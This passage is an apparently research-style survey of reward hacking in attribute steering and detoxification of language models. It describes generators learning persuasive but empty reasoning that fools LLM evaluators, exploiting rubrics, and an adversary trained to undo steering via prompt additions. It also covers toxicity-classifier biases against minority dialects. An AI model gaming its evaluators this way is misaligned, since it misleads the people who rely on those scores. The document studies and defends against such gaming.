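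The researchers suggest that the true answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Another possible explanation is that the reward is a log-probability, which falls very steeply as the probability nears zero. Suppose that a persuasive but wrong solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.999 on an ordinary problem, which adds 0.05 to the reward. On a problem where the evaluator has the true answer, a wrong solution lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.001, which subtracts 6.9. If the evaluator has the answer to one problem in 100, the generator gains about 5.0 in total from persuasion on the other 99 and loses 6.9 on that one.

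With the plain probability as the reward, persuasion would gain 4.9 and lose only 1.0, so it would still increase the total reward. About 5% of the problems would need known answers to remove that advantage. RLME also avoids shrinking the large penalty because, unlike GRPO, it does not divide rewards by their standard deviation within a group. The experiments did not vary these choices, so they don't show whether known answers for 1% of the problems would be enough with a different reward.

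### What could replace the known answers?

This failure is visible in mathematics because a program can measure accuracy without relying on the evaluator. If the task had been to write positive reviews, the developer would have seen only a steadily rising reward. They might have noticed the strange wording by reading samples, but they would have had no curve showing when the quality began to fall.

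The correct answer to a mathematics problem can be used to check every solution a model writes, so one label remains useful throughout training. Subjective attributes have no direct equivalent, because a label such as "positive" applies to only one text, and someone has to read each new text the model writes for the same prompt.

The closest equivalent would be to have people rate a small random share of the texts during training and use their ratings as the reward for those texts. For the fairly short run of four million scores considered earlier, 1% would be 40,000 ratings. These would cost about $3,300 at 8.3 cents each and take around 670 hours at a minute each. Many developers could afford that, but the raters would have to keep pace with the training. Their ratings would also be noisier than the answers to arithmetic problems, so a larger share might be necessary.

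Software can check part of some attributes. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions from a supplied passage, even where the passage contradicted common knowledge. They combined a verifiable reward for matching the reference answer with evaluator questions about what the match did not capture, such as whether the passage supported the model's answer. On a separate test with passages that contradict common knowledge, the model trained on the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for one trained on the reference answers alone. Accuracy on the ordinary test questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. They did not test whether the combination prevents a late collapse.

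### More judges and more questions

An obvious defence is to average several scorers, so that text which fools one of them is less likely to fool the rest. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. For the average of $m$ judges, this gives

$$\bar J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}B_j(y)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varepsilon_j$$

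where $B_j$ is the bias of judge $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is its noise. If the noise is independent between judges, four judges halve its standard deviation. Biases average out only if they differ, and a generator that maximises the average will seek out text that most of the judges overrate.

Rentschler and Roberts tried this with four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, so one very low probability could reduce it considerably. If three evaluators gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gave it 0.01, the reward would be the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, as the formula predicts for less noise, but accuracy collapsed in much the same way. The generator had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the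 evaluators accepted.

A more accurate judge helped more than averaging weak ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges against a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92%. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

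Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted material that was on topic but different from what the criterion required. This is further reason to expect that two judges of the same type will share many of their errors.

Adding questions can close a known gap, as ZYN's question about repetition partly did, but models can still exploit a long list of questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini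 kept rising to 72%.

Their remedy is to leave out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model, and the late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
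|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average of the runs that left out criteria.

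Several rewordings of one question add less protection than the same number of different questions. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a group, which raised Claude's score further. A developer who scores one attribute with several paraphrases faces the same problem. Averaging the paraphrases reduces sensitivity to wording, but a text that satisfies one of them for the wrong reason will probably satisfy the others too.

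### Fresh labels on current output

Relabelling addresses the mismatch between the scorer's training data and the text it scores. People label some of the model's latest output, the developer retrains the scorer on these labels, and the model's training resumes. If the model has learned to write about weddings or repeat itself, the newly labelled text will include examples of that. In 2019, style-transfer researchers had to retrain their classifier in a similar way, but without new human labels.

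Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the scorers had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the generator wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers. The researchers then trained a new scorer and optimised the generator against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

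Overoptimisation decreased with each round, and the score from the large model rose. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Keeping the labels from all previous rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of that benefit may come from having more labels, since the scorer had four times as many by the fourth round as in the first.

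The version of the generator that each round starts from also matters. Restarting from the original model each time worked reliably, whereas continuing from the latest version often failed to undo behavior learned in an early round. A better scorer alone does not repair a damaged generator, especially one whose outputs now vary so little that it rarely produces anything better to reward.

The same model supplied both the simulated labels and the measure of success in these results, so the two are perfectly consistent. Human labels would be noisier, and people can share a scorer's biases. Pang and colleagues consider relabelling effective if the developer can afford enough good labels and enough rounds, but warn that an unrepresentative group of annotators could lead the generator to amplify that group's preferences.

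Relabelling gives up the main convenience of a zero-shot classifier, not needing labelled examples of the attribute. But a few hundred labels on current output would show whether the classifier still works, before the developer decides whether to retrain it.

### Keeping the output close to good examples

Pang and colleagues propose adding a discriminator to the reward, but they did not test this. A discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish the model's output from human text, so it would penalise obviously unnatural writing, including the two-word summaries and the one-sentence abstract. The developer would have to keep retraining it during reinforcement learning, because the generator would otherwise learn to exploit it like any other fixed scorer. Pang and colleagues also note that discriminators have a poor record as the main way to train text generators.

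The choice of human text would matter too. A discriminator trained on ordinary film reviews, many of them negative, could treat positivity as a sign of machine writing. The human examples would need to have the target attribute, and selecting them again requires some labels.

There is better evidence for mixing reinforcement learning with ordinary training on good examples. Hu and colleagues used this method to prevent the one-sentence abstracts. Before reinforcement learning, they had the model write nine abstracts for each request and kept the one that matched the most attributes. They then trained on both signals at once, with the total loss

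$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where the first term comes from the reward and the second is the usual next-token loss on the selected abstracts. The weight $\gamma$ fell from 2 to 0.5 during training, which kept the style stable at first and later gave the reward more influence.

Reinforcement learning alone improved the match with the requested attributes but sharply lowered MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones. Adding the selected examples preserved almost all of the improvement and kept MAUVE high. Using the best of nine abstracts also worked better than using randomly chosen ones. The evidence comes from biomedical text and automatic measures, and no one rated the abstracts by hand.

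The examples are fairly safe because selecting from nine texts does not move far from the original model. By the formula in the previous section, the divergence is at most log 9 − 8/9, or about 1.3 nats. A one-sentence abstract can be selected only if the model already writes one among the nine. The method is convenient for zero-shot steering because it requires no human-written examples with the attribute. It requires a base model that sometimes produces good text with the attribute, and a scorer that can recognise such text when choosing among only nine.

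### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep a version of the model saved before quality began to fall. Rentschler and Roberts report that stopping training based on validation accuracy avoids the collapse in mathematics, although the evaluator remains just as exploitable. In the experiments on leaving out criteria, stopping at the right time would have preserved more quality than the proposed remedy did.

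The reward usually keeps rising, so it cannot show when to stop training. The developer needs another measurement, such as human ratings or a stronger judge used at intervals. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but they could afford it because they ran it only every 20 steps.

Sample size limits what a developer can detect with human ratings. If people accept about half of the texts, the acceptance rate in a sample of 200 has a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 5 points. A fall of 21 points, as in the science experiment, would be obvious, but a fall of three points, as in medicine, could easily be chance. To detect the smaller fall, the developer would need many more ratings or would have to combine several checkpoints.

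Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They placed the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\bar\ell_{\text{without}}(y)-\bar\ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big]$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$. The difference $\Delta$ is normally negative. For example, if the answers average −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.2 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As training teaches the model to write such answers without the rubric, $\Delta$ should move towards zero.

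In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the reward from the panel of stronger models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of it. With the weaker training judge, $\Delta$ and the panel's reward both peaked partway through, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. The same approach could work for an attribute if the developer described it in the prompt. However, the model must be able to follow the description, which would rule out a model like GPT-2, and the researchers tested the approach only on rubrics for medical and scientific answers.

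Early stopping also helps only if the model is good at some point during training. In the Sudoku experiment with wrong labels, most generated grids were invalid throughout reinforcement learning, so no stopping point would have produced a good generator. Plain imitation of the same flawed data worked far better.

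## Did models steered away from toxic text become less toxic?

Human raters found that the steered models produced less toxic text. But after strong steering, most of the text the automatic scorer still flagged was harmless. The steered models also became worse at modelling text about minority groups and text in African-American English, largely because the scorer tends to misclassify such text as toxic.

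### What a Perspective score means

Much of this research relied on Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a reader would see the comment this way. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted on GitHub, uses the example of a 0.8 score for "You are an idiot", meaning eight out of ten people would call it toxic.

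Like other classifier probabilities, the toxicity score does not measure severity, so a crude insult and a death threat could both score 0.95. Researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for example, interprets a higher value as "a greater level of toxicity".

Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a reliable probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrates it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalises scores on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, which is unlike any real collection of text. On such a dataset, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that a toxic text is four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only 5% of texts are toxic, the probability that a text with that score is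 toxic is 4 × 0.05/(4 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 17%.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues turned Perspective into a standard test for language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic.

The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. With $t(c_{p,i})$ for the Perspective score of continuation $i$ of prompt $p$, and $|\mathcal{P}|$ for the number of prompts, the two metrics are

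$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p}\max_{i\le 25}t(c_{p,i})$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{\text{number of prompts with}\ \max_{i\le 25}t(c_{p,i})>0.5}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. The toxicity probability would be 0.48 even if each continuation had an independent chance of just 2.6% of scoring above 0.5, so it does not mean that half of GPT-2's text was toxic.

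Both metrics depend on the highest of 25 scores. This suits a test of worst cases, but it also selects texts whose toxicity Perspective overestimates, just as best-of-N sampling selects texts that the reward overrates. Perspective was also less accurate on machine-written text. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts by hand, and their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

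### Driving the score towards zero

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how far these metrics could fall and whether people would agree with the result. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and had learned from C4, a large collection of web text. They tried three interventions, alone and in combination:

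- Training filter: they removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- Output filter: a BERT classifier scored up to four continuations. The software returned the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- PPLM: they steered the model with the plug-and-play method from the first section, using a small toxicity classifier.

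| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

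The output filter was the most effective single method, although it only chooses among four texts. The result for the training filter is partly circular because Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to select the training data and to score the model's toxicity. They used a separate classifier for the output filter to avoid this.

With all three interventions, the toxicity probability was one sixth of the best earlier result for toxic prompts and one seventeenth for non-toxic prompts. The probability was then 0.01, so it could hardly fall further.

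### What people thought of the text

For the human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model. They deliberately included many with high Perspective scores, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three of 49 annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Ratings of "toxic" and "very toxic" counted as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, so the average, like Perspective's score, reflects how many people object rather than how strongly. Agreement between annotators was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

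The interventions also lowered human toxicity ratings, and versions of the model with lower average Perspective scores had lower average human ratings, with few exceptions. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter lowered the average human rating from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English and from 0.11 to 0.02 for those in African-American English. Each average comes from only 100 texts, so neither drop is conclusive by itself, but both are consistent with the larger experiment.

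Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, people judged fewer and fewer toxic as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives. Their average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85 while their average human score dropped to nearly zero (DeepMind, 2021).

This can happen even if the classifier gets no worse. Steering makes toxic text rarer, so false positives make up more of what the classifier flags, as they do for any rare attribute. Steering may also remove the kinds of abuse that classifiers recognise most easily, which would make scores on the remaining text even less informative.

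Some of the false positives come from the test's format. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can split the last word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which may trigger the classifier. Welbl and colleagues therefore showed annotators longer texts without incomplete final sentences. They found that human ratings and Perspective scores tended to agree more on longer continuations.

Early progress on the metric was therefore real, but a developer who lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01 may mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions would make the text less toxic to human readers. Many detoxification results, including ZYN's, lack the human ratings that could settle this.

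### Why the errors fall on minority groups

The false positives were not random. Among the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace such errors to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Many abusive comments target minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text labeled toxic. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English also tend to mistake it for abuse. A classifier trained on these labels treats the words and the dialect themselves as signs of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues mention that Jigsaw's own early tests found high toxicity scores for harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

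Steering then passes the error on to the language model. A training filter removes harmless documents about the group, so the model has less text about the group to learn from. When the classifier supplies a reward, the model learns to avoid mentioning the group. Suppose that two harmless sentences, "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man", have toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 minus the score. As in the earlier film-review example, the reward difference is 0.5, so at the optimum under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, the odds of the first sentence relative to the second fall by a factor of about 148.

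This is the same kind of accidental correlation that taught a translation model to add needless ellipses. It is harder to notice than the ellipses, which are visible in a single text, because a reader would have to look at many texts to see that a group is missing. Xu and colleagues expect similar effects when developers steer for sentiment, because sentiment datasets are often biased against certain racial groups.

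### How much worse the models became

Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering harmed the model by its loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic (about 1.2 times the perplexity) and by 0.90 on those most likely to be toxic (about 2.5 times). Overall, the filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. The filter is meant to make the model somewhat worse at toxic text, but it also made a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal states less accurate, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

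On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the ethnic categories, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised that loss the most. Filtering can evidently create a bias that the original model did not have. It also widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering raised the loss more for African-American English.

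Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium with other methods. They compared tweets in white-aligned English with versions of the same tweets in African-American English, so the subject matter was the same. A separate set of harmless tweets mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on those mentioning minorities. With GeDi, stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on white-aligned English before steering and almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Part of the overall rise in perplexity probably came from training the methods on online comments rather than tweets.

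Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the steered models with continuations from the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, and all except further training on non-toxic text made the writing less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English, where every steered model was more likely than the original to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with prompts in white-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, found differences of at most 4% in their annotators' ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency. But their annotators did not compare texts side by side, and an average over all prompts can hide a decline in one dialect.

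Perspective's scores were misleading when comparing dialects. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for white-aligned English. After the strictest filtering, it was 0.22 and 0.14. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering.

Loss can also conceal harm. Suppose that an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. The filtered model then produces each text at least $\epsilon$ times as often as the original model did, so the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

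$$-\frac{1}{n}\log\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the filter can make texts about a group up to 100 times rarer while raising the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap in loss does not rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

### The measure changed without notice

Perspective's scores also changed because Jigsaw retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%, which does not match its counts). Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, about 5,200 still did.

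Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Some disguised or unusual swearwords that had scored low now scored high. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), which came out between the two scorings, describes a new model that reads text character by character. That model may account for some of these changes.

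A better classifier still breaks comparisons with older results. UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the updated classifier scored the same texts at 23.6%. A new method that scored 28% on the updated classifier would have looked better than UDDIA's published figure, even though UDDIA scored lower on that same classifier. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the scores did not all shift by the same amount. UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods after rescoring.

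HELM, a Stanford benchmark that publicly ranks models, had the same problem because it added models at different times and kept their original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of all 37 models, 24 positions in the main toxicity ranking changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic texts fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Researchers who rescored only the continuations introduced another error. Models looked safer on the "toxic" prompts than they were, because thousands of those prompts no longer counted as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time, which is possible only if researchers publish their models' outputs.

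### After Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective closes on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool. After that, no one will be able to use it to rescore text. Jigsaw is not helping users move to a replacement.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers to see how much research depended on Perspective. Sixty-one used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. Using it for both compounds its errors. If Perspective removes harmless text about gay people from the training data and then scores the resulting model, it rates the model as less toxic for not writing such text. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. A long continuation could therefore turn abusive after that point without affecting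 its score.

So that researchers can keep studying Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query because Perspective's version number is not public. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, which remain available from the original datasets. Developers of new classifiers can compare their scores with Perspective's on these texts, but no one can use the release to score a new model's output.

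The alternatives to Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, which makes them similar to the zero-shot classifiers described earlier. Their weights are public, so researchers can keep using the same version, but the results depend on how each user words the policy.

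Many researchers now use an LLM judge. *TriEval* (2026) does so to avoid relying on a service that may change, although a commercial language model can change too. Evidence suggests that LLM judges are also more accurate. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which proprietary language models detected harmful content better than the leading commercial tools.

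*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 120 LLM judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and rating scale, with human ratings of 521 sentences. Fifteen people rated each sentence for toxicity from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings were off by 0.16 points. The classifiers Perspective and Detoxify were off by 0.82 and 1.03 points, and both rated the sentences too low. But the researchers stretched the classifiers' probabilities over the seven-point scale, so that 0.5 became a 4. Some of the classifiers' apparent error may therefore come from treating a probability as a degree of severity.

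The judges' errors on individual sentences were larger than these averages, exceeding half a point for 83% of the combinations. The scale also affected their ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" instead of moderately toxic.

A language model wrote the sentences to cover the whole range of toxicity, so the study does not test judges on the output of a heavily steered model, where real toxicity is rare and Perspective was least reliable. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers with public weights. They ask anyone who uses an LLM judge to publish its prompt and settings.

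## How can one check that steered text has the intended attribute?

Developers cannot use the score they optimised to check that the text has the intended attribute, so they need another source, such as a different classifier, an LLM judge or human readers. Automatic evaluators cost much less than human readers, but they may share the errors that the generator has learned to exploit.

Suppose that the attribute score for film reviews rises from 0.50 to 0.95 during training. If $q$ is the share of readers who would accept the reviews and $e$ is the classifier's average error, the score is $s=q+e$, and any change in it splits the same way:

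$$\Delta s=\Delta q+\Delta e$$

The score alone does not separate real improvement from error. A gain of 0.45 could mean that 45% more of the reviews would satisfy readers, or that no more would. In the Sudoku experiments from the first section, most of the reward was error.

A milder version of the problem arises when a developer uses a score only to choose settings. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four diffusion language models towards a sentiment, a topic or a level of formality by altering their internal activations. They tried 20 steering strengths, kept the one with the highest classifier confidence among those that passed a quality limit, and reported that confidence. The reported figure is therefore biased upwards (the winner's curse), and the choice favours strengths that happen to exploit the classifier.

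One of their results shows that text can get a high classifier score without being fluent. With one of the steering schedules they tested, a model called DREAM wrote text that the classifier labeled as sports with 100% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the text's fluency at an average of 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.75 without steering. The text's perplexity was 48, so it still met the quality limit for that model, a perplexity below 100.

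### Three kinds of check

The table compares the options, using the prices per label from the first section. Those prices were for short comments, so long reviews would cost more to label.

| Check | What it can miss | Cost for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out classifier | Errors it shares with the reward, and any flaw unrelated to the attribute | Well under $1, plus the labelled data to train it |
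| LLM judge | Errors it shares with the reward, and sameness across texts | About $1 |
| Human raters | Small changes in quality, and sameness across texts | About $83 per rater |

A held-out classifier takes little enough compute to run on every text, but it measures only the attribute it was trained on. A sentiment classifier can correctly label a page of repeated praise as positive. An LLM judge can also rate fluency and relevance if the prompt includes them. In their prompt for rating attributes, Zhou and colleagues instruct the judge to count "match match match" as text about sports. This is a sensible way to measure topic separately from quality, but it means that a high topic score is no evidence that the text is readable.

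Human raters can also be asked too narrow a question. CARP's readers, for example, only had to pick the label that best fitted a story. Raters also disagree with each other, and because they usually read one text at a time, they may not notice when a generator produces the same review repeatedly.

### When is a held-out evaluator independent?

A held-out evaluator is a scorer that the developer uses only for evaluation and never optimises against. For detecting reward gaming, it is independent if its errors are unrelated to the reward's errors, which holding it out does not guarantee.

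The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $e_r$ be the reward's error on a text and $e_h$ the evaluator's, both averaging zero on ordinary text. If the errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_h$, then

$$E[e_h\mid e_r]=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_r}\,e_r$$

Suppose that optimisation selects texts that the reward overrates by 0.20 on average, and that the two scorers' errors have the same standard deviation and correlation $\rho$. With $\rho=0$, the evaluator rates those texts correctly on average, so the average gap between the two scores equals the whole error. With $\rho=0.5$, the evaluator overrates them by 0.10, so the gap equals only half the error. With $\rho=1$, the two scores agree, so the check detects none of the error.

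Two scorers can agree because both are accurate or because both make the same mistakes. Only labels from a third source, normally people, can distinguish these cases by showing whether the scorers' errors are correlated.

Training the evaluating classifier on separate data makes it only weakly independent of the classifier used for steering. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations and used its gradients to steer the model towards several tones or debating styles at once. They measured the result with a second classifier, trained with the same architecture and procedure on separate labelled activations. They did not use this second classifier's gradients for steering, but they did use it to choose which layer of the model to steer, so the method was partly optimised against it.

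The researchers then asked an LLM judge which of two steering methods had produced the attributes more strongly. They used the attribute combinations on which the evaluation classifier found the largest differences between the methods, where agreement should have been easiest. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. Random guessing would match the classifier at least that often about 15% of the time, so this is weak support for the classifier.

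In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the optimised score from the reported one more carefully. They built MANCELLE-3B, a language model with a separate input channel for steering signals, and tested whether an adversary could undo the steering by adding text to the user's prompt. They used GRPO to train the adversary, another small language model, to write a 64-token addition that would remove the steered concept from the reply while keeping the reply coherent.

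A four-billion-parameter judge running locally supplied the adversary's reward, while the larger GPT-5.6 Luna produced every reported score. Two judges were used because of cost. Training each adversary required scoring 3,200 replies, from 16 additions on five instructions at each of 40 steps. Training a separate adversary for each of 50 concepts under each of 16 combinations of model and steering method required scoring about 2.6 million.

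This arrangement can detect some exploitation. When Qwen2.5-3B was steered by an instruction in its prompt, Luna's average concept score fell from 1.22 to 0.27 out of 2. Luna's scores would have stayed high if the adversary had only found quirks peculiar to the local judge. MANCELLE-3B's score barely changed, from 1.38 to 1.33.

However, the researchers trained the local judge on about 60,000 of Luna's ratings. On 800 held-out texts, its concept scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.875 with Luna's. If Luna tends to score a concept too low when the reply expresses it indirectly, the local judge will have learned to do the same. The adversary could then get a reward by making the reply less direct, and Luna's score would also wrongly indicate that the concept was gone.

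Luna's concept ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ratings on a different sample of 150 texts. Luna's ratings therefore seem to agree more closely with the other judge's than with people's. This doesn't prove that the two judges share errors, because the samples and types of correlation differ and the human ratings are noisy. To measure any shared errors, the researchers would need human ratings of texts that both judges had scored.

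An evaluator is more independent of the reward if it differs in its training labels, its underlying model and the way it scores text. Even then, the two can share a weakness, as when four different evaluators all accepted RLME's empty reasoning.

### Separate scores for attribute and quality

Style-transfer researchers sought better evaluation metrics before LLM judges became common. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) proposed separate metrics for how strongly the style changed, how well the content was preserved and how natural the result was. On restaurant and business reviews, these metrics agreed better with human judgements than earlier ones did. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) reviewed 23 papers and found that the usual metrics were easy to game. It recommended multiplying each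 sentence's scores together before averaging across sentences, so that a system cannot score well by getting the style right in some sentences and being fluent in others.

Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed *CTRLEval*, a metric that needs neither reference texts nor additional training. It turns coherence, consistency and relevance to the attribute into fill-in-the-blank tasks and uses a pretrained model's probabilities as the scores. These scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other metrics tested. A new metric of this kind has a temporary advantage because no existing generator has been trained to exploit it.

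Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, applied the idea of separate scores to steering in general. Their benchmark has 500 concepts described in plain language, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model under test has to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. An LLM judge then gives the answer three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2:

- **Concept:** how well the answer incorporates the concept.
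- **Instruction:** how well the answer relates to the instruction.
- **Fluency:** how fluent the answer is.

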